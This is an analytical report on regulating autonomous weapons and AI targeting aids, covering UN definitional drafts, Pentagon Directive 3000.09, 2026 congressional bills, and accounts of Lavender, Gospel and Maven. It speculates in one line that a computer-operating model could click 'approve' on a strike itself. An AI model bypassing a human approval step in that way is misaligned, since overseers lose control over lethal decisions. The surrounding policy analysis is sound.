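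Another difficulty is that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon waits, as Ireland's delegate pointed out. The Chair added the phrase "the moment of engagement" because a weapon could lie dormant for weeks and still attack a target that people had once chosen. Singapore's delegate objected that nobody can specify the exact moment of impact even for an ordinary torpedo, and Britain's delegate preferred "circumstances of engagement".

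The same drones, with the same capabilities, flew both missions, and only the officer's preparation differed. A strict capability test would include them on both days, but the exception excludes them on the first. The Chair recorded that the two sentences must be read together, but did not record which prevails when a weapon can be used either way. If the exception prevails, an inspector would need the mission records as well as the drone.

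### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". Moyes wrote his paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes the term. He describes a process in which sensors collect data, software analyses them and the weapon applies force, all without human involvement and within an "envelope" of time and space. People can control such a weapon by limiting the size of the envelope and what the sensors register as a target.

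The December draft adopts this idea but drops the word "meaningful". It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that attacks comply with international humanitarian law, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The Pentagon's own rule uses a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some campaigners regarded the removal of "meaningful" as a loss, and a side event at the final session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

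"Context-appropriate" by itself does not tell a commander much. The draft is more useful where it lists measures that governments should take:

- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the system can undertake autonomously.
- Keep the system under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission.
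- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

A commander using a weapon like the Harpy might allow it to attack only radars, within a ten-kilometre square, for two hours, with one strike per weapon. After launch, nobody approves the strike, supervises the weapon or can veto the attack. This is a fourth reading of "human control", in which people set limits beforehand on what the weapon can do without them.

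These measures leave governments a lot of discretion. The draft contains no numbers, so a limit of six months would still count as a limit on duration. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after a week may need no means of recall during that week. The term "military objects" is stricter, because taken literally it would keep autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers, though the measure is only something governments "should" do.

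Turkey's delegate said for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point fits the December draft, since a limit on duration would be pointless if someone controlled the weapon throughout. The first point matters more, because if those references add nothing to existing law, a government that ignores the list has broken no new rule.

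### Who checks the target

The ICRC and Sari disagree about what "assessment of legal obligations by a human" means. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because nobody intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it could make will be lawful. The ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and time because nobody could be sure of this for a weapon operating across a whole province for a month.

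Sari replies that the law requires attackers to verify each particular object they attack. A commander can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but can't know whether an object that a sensor detects an hour later will be a launcher or an ice-cream van. Some checks must therefore happen after the weapon is activated, and if the weapon chooses its own targets, only the weapon can make them. If the law required people to make every such check, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Yet the ICRC proposes to ban only unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

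He sees three ways to comply. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. It could make the legal assessment itself, which current systems cannot do well enough when they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a situation beyond its abilities, which means the army gives up some targets.

Sari is right that people cannot finish checking a target before anyone has found it, but his argument strengthens the case for tight limits. A Harpy compares signals with a fixed library, and an operator can estimate how often it will be wrong. That estimate becomes less reliable as the area grows, the mission lengthens and the target category becomes vaguer, and the ICRC wants to restrict all three.

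### The cuts in the final week

One paragraph of the December draft went beyond forbidding uses and included a duty to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that armies cannot use lawfully. The Chair removed that paragraph on September 3. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, which leaves the text much closer to a ban on use alone.

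Human Rights Watch attributes further cuts to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. By its account, the final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Austria's delegate later complained that a few unnamed delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

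The loss of the requirement for predictability and explainability matters most for general-purpose models. The June draft would have required an autonomous weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon with a fixed library of radar signals could probably have met that standard, but meeting it with a large neural network that interprets camera images would have been much harder. The requirement might therefore have restricted such models more than anything in paragraph 25.

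### A new treaty or existing law

The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's definition "workable and principled", warned against narrowing it, and supported the draft's prohibitions. Human Rights Watch considers even the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and counted 76 countries in favour in September, 70 of them members of the convention. Austria's delegate argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Supporters also point to gaps in accountability, because the law of armed conflict places obligations on governments and individuals, not on machines.

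Russia and the United States both consider existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate sees no convincing case for further restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. He accepts that human control is important but wants each government to decide what form it takes. The United States also rejects the idea of a gap in responsibility. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) states that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for what they do with an autonomous weapon.

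The sceptics have a good argument against the prohibitions, because a rule against using weapons that cannot comply with the law forbids something already illegal. Their argument is much weaker against the limits on area, duration and number of engagements. Existing law requires precautions, but it does not require autonomous weapons to have a time limit. A treaty would add most by turning those limits into duties, which Turkey resists in its statement.

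### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating new rules. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the blockage to Russia.

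On November 21 the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as an extension of discussions, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described it as a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument". The verb "elaborate" is consistent with both accounts, because governments that want a treaty can start writing one while the others keep talking for two years.

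### A general-purpose model connected to a weapon

A general-purpose model on a server is not an autonomous weapon under any of these drafts, because they all require a combination that includes a weapon. A developer who publishes an open-weight model is therefore not producing an autonomous weapon, but an army that connects the model to an armed drone may be, and the work could take an afternoon. Paragraph 25 applies mainly to the deployment, rather than to the model or the workflow.

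Mexico's delegate valued the phrase "functionally integrated" because it does not require the parts of a system to be physically joined, and the Chair regarded "operate together" as a simpler way to say the same thing. A model in a data centre and a missile launcher a thousand kilometres away could therefore form one system. Australia's delegate did not want the text to cover decision-support software that only supplies information. The text mostly excludes such software anyway, provided that a person really chooses the target or fires the weapon.

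In the imaginary operations centre, the model sends its strike order to a unit once an officer clicks "approve". If soldiers in that unit fire the weapon, the model has not engaged anything. If the order goes instead to a launcher with no crew, the officer's click is the only human step left, and a software setting may be all that requires it. If an administrator can switch that setting to automatic approval, the model and launcher together are arguably capable of selecting and engaging targets by themselves, even if the army has never used automatic approval. A model that can operate a computer might also be able to click "approve".

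The answer depends on whether "capable" refers to what the system can do as installed, with its present permissions, or to what it could do after someone changes a setting. Neither the December draft nor the Chair's statement settles this. The broader reading would prevent an army from keeping an automatic mode in reserve while describing its system as human-controlled. It would also cover many systems that people control carefully, since almost any approval step in software can be removed.

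General-purpose models also make it harder to limit targets. The Harpy can attack only what is in its library, whereas an officer could instruct a model in ordinary language to "attack vehicles that look as if they are preparing an ambush". That instruction sets the characteristics of potential targets, so the system still meets the definition, but it hardly limits the types of targets, because what counts as preparing an ambush depends on the model and could change overnight with a software update. Under the December draft, governments should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets. An army that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat the review each time.

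A treaty could define a system's capability as what it can do as installed, without new software, new permissions or changed settings. It could also require a separate lock on any automatic mode. Conn et al. (2025) find autonomous functions throughout modern weapons, from navigation to target identification, which is why the whole installation matters more than any one part. Under this definition, an army could use a general-purpose model for summaries and maps without turning every connected weapon into an autonomous one, as long as the model could fire only through a person. If the army let them in, inspectors could test the connection between the model and the weapon without having to understand the model.

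## The Pentagon's rule: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military has had its own rule on autonomous weapons since 2012, two years before the Geneva talks began. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on January 25, 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

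The rule's central sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines about 20 terms but does not define "appropriate".

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target includes identifying it, so the directive avoids the UN dispute over "identify" as a third verb.

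Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore still count as autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific group but a model of tank cannot, which is close to the distinction the UN Chair made. The weapon's software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire.

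The first definition depends on what a weapon can do and the last on what the department intends. A launcher that normally waits for an officer's click, but could fire without it after a change of settings, seems to fit both. The directive handles this case better than the UN drafts do. The launcher needs review if the department intends it to work autonomously in any mode. Otherwise it does not, but commanders may not use it autonomously, or modify it to work that way, without specific approval. In the imaginary operations centre, switching to automatic approval would itself need permission. That is a sensible place to apply the rule, although it relies on the military to record its intentions honestly.

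The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, had "human operator" where the new one has "operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* discusses the change and the objections to it. The change makes little formal difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before troops receive the weapon, a second round is required, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and will stop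 or request more input if it can't. They also check the risks to people and things that aren't targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

The table applies the directive to some simple cases.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
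| The same gun, set to fire at people in small boats | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Drone that searches a valley for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that picks which enemy radios to disrupt | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| Anti-tank mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Program that writes target lists and has no connection to a weapon | Outside the directive, if it isn't part of a weapon system | No |

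Each exemption for autonomous weapons covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so an autonomous weapon that selects people needs the senior review unless someone waives it. The exemptions lift only the review, so the ship's gun must still allow appropriate human judgment. The directive doesn't cover mines, so that requirement doesn't apply to the mine.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in it requests a waiver. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department has had to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that nobody has to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

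The directive does not ban any category of weapon, though its reviewers can refuse individual weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare describes the belief that it does as a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the department.

It is hard to tell how often reviewers have refused a system. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular system. Congress now receives annual reports on approvals and deployments, and will continue to receive them until the end of 2029.

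### Judgment about the attack, not control of each shot

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that the directive requires people to be involved in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but does not require them to control the weapon manually. An officer who studies the valley, decides that any armour there must be hostile and launches drones to hunt until dusk has exercised that kind of judgment, even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

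The central sentence requires a weapon's design to *allow* judgment, so a console that displays everything an officer could want to know would satisfy it even if the officer never looked at the console. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and the department's AI principles require personnel to exercise judgment. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for thinking or specifies which facts a person must have seen.

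The directive does require that operators get interfaces they can readily understand, and that the technology be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". The UN group dropped similar requirements in September 2026. The directive's requirements would be hard for a large general-purpose model to meet, but they may not have been applied to one yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the department uses any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon.

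### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline for the update was September 3. It is not publicly clear whether the department has issued it, so the January 2023 wording is the latest anyone can cite with confidence. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

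The memorandum gives few instructions about the content of the update. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". On its own, the controllability requirement is weaker than the old standard, since people can monitor a missile strike and correct the software only afterwards. But the memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to delete the old standard. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask how the update would prevent harm from autonomous weapons.

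Another clause rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". So the next president could revoke the ban on using AI to remove the human from the loop in nuclear weapons decisions, even though no agency could waive it. Section 1638, on AI and nuclear safeguards, remains in force because Congress enacted it.

### What the 2026 bills would prohibit

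Several Democratic members of Congress proposed writing limits into law. *AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page summary of Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill from her office, lists three prohibited uses by the department. It gives the reasons for each ban, such as keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons "solely with the Commander in Chief", but omits the bill's waiver. The strength of the bans would depend largely on who could invoke that waiver and for how long.

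The Senate Armed Services Committee worked from a different text when it drafted the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's language mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

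| Use | AI Guardrails Act (summary) | Coons–Reed bill | Committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "launch or detonation of nuclear weapons" | "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" | "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |
| Monitoring people at home | "Domestic mass surveillance" | Monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a warrant, with an exception for lawful activities | Based on Coons–Reed, and less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals |
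| Lethal force | Autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement" | Lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |

The nuclear clause would be the firmest of the three. It would turn a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards into a flat prohibition. But it covers only the decision to initiate a launch or detonation, so a model could still be used to assess whether an attack was under way. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

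The Coons–Reed clause on domestic monitoring would seem strict without its final exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data", apparently to cover data that agencies buy from brokers. But if another law permits those purchases, the exception may allow them.

On lethal force, the committee's text would make two substantive changes to the directive. The secretary of defense would have to "ensure personnel exercise" judgment, whereas the directive only requires a design that allows it. The text also lists what a weapon must have: supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Read strictly, this list would rule out a drone that flies beyond radio range and picks its own target. Militaries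 want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating when they lose contact with a pilot, which jamming can cause.

"Ultimate human responsibility" adds less than the list. The phrase does not appear in the main provisions of the Coons–Reed bill. It probably comes from Kelly, since Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) credits his amendment for it. A commander can be responsible for a strike without having had any chance to prevent it. The phrase would help an investigator find someone to blame without giving engineers a design requirement.

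The Coons–Reed bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but oddly, its two levels describe danger rather than judgment. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The definition doesn't specify what a person must do at either level, although the bill bans lethal force without the appropriate level of human judgment.

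Its exceptions are also broader than the directive's. Supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks would be exempt from the requirement of human judgment as well as the review. After finding that a weapon nobody continuously monitors is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, the secretary could exempt it too, unless a defence committee objected within 30 days.

The bill is poorly suited to general-purpose models. Its review covers any "artificial intelligence capability", which could include a model that answers questions about taking leave. Yet its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this could exempt the same model even when it ranks targets.

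The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10 and voted 18 to 9 to send it to the full Senate. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. As of July 2026 neither version was law, and Basumallik and colleagues thought the final text might differ substantially from both.

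### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

In the UN talks, American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. Missile defence is the usual example. If twenty missiles are approaching a ship, a sailor who has to approve each shot may run out of time, and the gun is firing over open water, where few bystanders are at risk. The operator of a drone that hunts vehicles in a town has more time, and the drone can kill far more bystanders. If one rule covered both weapons, it could be too strict to protect the ship or too loose to restrain the use of the drone.

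Critics object that the department both sets the standard and decides whether it has complied. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, warned in a Small Wars Journal interview that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without Congress. He considers a statute necessary but not sufficient, because it could preserve the appearance of human control while actual control erodes.

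NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the product after deployment. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small, included some early-stage projects, and did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, but the directive relies on the same responsible-AI programme.

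The level of human judgment has to vary, as the defenders say, but that doesn't explain why nobody writes the levels down. The directive already treats missile defence separately, by target, supervision and kind of attack. It could do the same for other classes of weapon and state for each one what the operator must know, how long the weapon may search and whether someone must be able to recall it. The department could still waive a requirement in an emergency, and Congress would then know which one the department had waived.

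The reviewers may soon have much more to do. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Three officials can examine a few weapons closely, but a force that changes its software every month could overwhelm them. The directive requires a fresh review of a new version only if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved, and it sets no threshold for a substantial change.

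### Updating the definitions

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, Tan (2026) proposes updating the directive's definitions without replacing them, to address continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Before the 2023 version, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* likewise saw no need for a broad rewrite. This approach has a practical advantage because programme managers and lawyers have worked with the "select and engage" test for more than a decade.

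Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They argue that officials still apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the software that directs many drones may make the real choice. They would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

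They are right about where the choice happens, and the existing definition can probably be read that way already, since it concerns what a weapon system does, not what it is made of. Explicitly including software in the definition would settle the point. However, they add that the directive would then reach any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader than their definition. In the operations centre, a model that only summarised intercepted messages could lead to a kill without selecting or engaging anything.

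Even under the narrower definition, the operations centre would not need senior review as long as an officer chooses the target. The model could rank a dozen candidates and draft the order, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous, because the directive allows ranking and cueing if the operator keeps control of the selection. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House subcommittee is addressing this gap with language on AI that influences decisions about force through target development or "engagement recommendation".

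## Targeting software that recommends and officers who approve

A decision-support system informs, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon's directive and the UN drafts hardly restrict such software, although armies already use it to prepare hundreds of strikes a day. The best-known examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran in 2026.

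### From raw data to an approved strike

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher hidden in a town. Software can help with every step:

1. A program combines, or fuses, drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls on one map.
2. An image-recognition model marks a long vehicle behind a warehouse as a possible launcher, and an analyst nominates it as a target.
3. The program ranks it against other nominated targets, for example by how soon it might fire.
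4. The program matches a weapon to the target by comparing the aircraft and missiles within range.
5. Officers and lawyers check that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
6. A commander approves or refuses the strike.

Real armies divide the work into more stages. According to the Lieber Institute article, NATO staff test the intelligence behind a target before they validate it, and the people about to fire must confirm that the object in front of them is the validated target. Each stage removes candidate targets, so the commander never sees what the software left out earlier, just like the officer in the imaginary operations centre.

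### Lavender and Gospel

The main public account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024). They described a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members, such as their patterns of communication, and looked for the same ones in everyone else. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

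The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let staff adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man came home. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

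If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake. B.'s check would have caught only the women among them.

Gospel marks buildings instead of people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, on an AI-based system that produced 100 targets a day in 2021. Staff had sometimes produced 50 in a year. According to a former intelligence officer, a person checks each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

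The Israeli military denies that either tool chooses targets. In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its rules forbid using a suggestion from Gospel, or a name's presence in Lavender, as the sole basis for a target, and require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that links existing intelligence. In an earlier statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

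RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the systems. The officers' accounts aren't fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but the others said it got general approval at about that time. The military's denials are also hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In November 2023 its spokesperson promoted Gospel as a way to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". In a lecture that year, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a program that rated people by their resemblance to known militants.

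The military and the officers may disagree partly because the military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. A rule could require an independent examination of every name, and an officer under pressure could still treat 20 seconds as enough.

### The threshold as a decision

Someone must choose the score, from 1 to 100, at which a person becomes a target. The head of the AI centre said in the 2023 lecture that staff "determine the threshold". B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets, and that the program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

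Lowering the threshold can have a much larger effect than it seems to. Consider a hypothetical territory with a million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. At a threshold of 90, a program finds half of the militants and wrongly marks one in every thousand other adults, or 970 people. At 70, it finds nine in ten militants and wrongly marks two in every hundred others, or 19,400 people.

| Threshold | Militants marked | Other people marked | Share of the list who are not militants |
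|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 970 | 6% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 19,400 | 42% |

Most people in the territory aren't militants, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 adds more than 18,000 people who aren't militants, without considering any of them individually. The officer who later approves the names might see the same screen at either threshold. An accuracy check at one threshold also doesn't establish accuracy at another, so Lavender's reported 90 percent may not apply to the days when the army lowered the threshold.

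Sylvia (2025) argues that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even if the systems behind it are accurate. The choice of training examples can have the same effect. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data, though he did not consider them militants. As a result, the program learned to flag people who communicate like civil servants.

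People did decide whom to attack, but some of their decisions covered thousands of people at once. A rule that applies only to the final approval would miss those decisions.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video. The user then selects the target, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

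*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

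Palantir later added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to Maven. Staff can question the models in ordinary language, and according to a former Maven technology chief, the models can find patterns across thousands of image detections and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026.

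CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, and Vision of Humanity put the total by April 9 at more than 13,000. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each, because many teams work at the same time and staff can prepare targets long before a war.

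The Decoder summarises newspaper reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes. If the reports are right, software took part in every step before approval. The reports don't make clear which tasks Claude performed and which Maven's other programs performed, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. RTÉ also quotes him as saying that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds".

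### Why the definitions leave this software out

Lavender, Gospel and Maven fall outside the usual definitions of autonomous weapons because a person approves the target and someone else usually fires. The officers who spoke to +972 said the army attacked junior militants with unguided bombs. Such a bomb is less autonomous than a modern anti-tank missile, even if a program picked its target.

Lavender is more clearly separate from the weapon than Maven, whose users can order a strike from the same screen that displays the target. Even with Maven, a pilot or gun crew normally carries out the order. The definitions also don't specify what a person must do to intervene, so an officer's approval counts as human intervention whether the officer listens for a male voice or studies the evidence for an hour.

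### Tests for when advice becomes a decision

A drafter who wants to cover such software needs another way to tell advice from a decision. The table applies five possible tests. Lavender has two columns because the two accounts of it lead to different answers. The answers under the military's account mostly apply to Gospel too.

| Test | Lavender, by the officers' account | Lavender, by the military's account | Maven | Records needed |
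|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | An officer | An intelligence officer for the target, a commander for the strike | The chain of command | Signed approvals |
| Could that person have decided otherwise? | Hardly, since staff were to treat a marked name as an order | Yes, at each step | Yes by design, but nobody outside knows how this worked in Iran | Orders, quotas, time per target, treatment of officers who refused |
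| Did they have independent information? | Almost none | Yes, the intelligence behind each suggestion | Possibly, since the original video is available | Logs of what each person opened before approving |
| Does approval ever depart from the recommendation? | If the target was a woman, or too many civilians would die | No public figures | No public figures | Rejection rates and the reasons given |
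| Who set the threshold and the options? | The army, which changed the threshold to meet demand | The account mentions no threshold | No public record of the thresholds, while an algorithm ranks the weapons | Dated settings, with the name of whoever changed them |

The signature is the easiest thing to prove, but it identifies whom to blame without showing what that person did. It also hardly distinguishes one system from another, since all three columns have one and so would almost any system that an army wanted to defend.

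Freedom to refuse is a better test, although an officer can be free to refuse and still have no reason to. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that a survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The strike passes the first two tests because the commander was free to hold fire. To judge it properly, we would need to know what the commander had learned about the vehicle besides the fact that software had found it.

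Independent information is hard to define. Maven drew on 179 sources in one US command in 2024. An officer who checks a yellow box against the original video has a separate basis for judgment, because the box doesn't change the video, but asking a language model to explain its own summary doesn't provide one. A useful rule would therefore require access to the original evidence, not just to a second screen from the same program.

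An auditor can count how often officers reject the software's recommendations, and Europe's highest court looks at something similar when a lender relies on a credit score. But a low rejection rate could mean either excellent software or inattentive officers. If a program is wrong 10 percent of the time, an officer who reviews 50 names a day should reject about five. An army could also slip false targets into the queue and count how many its officers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with images of weapons that aren't in the bags. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would do poorly on such a test.

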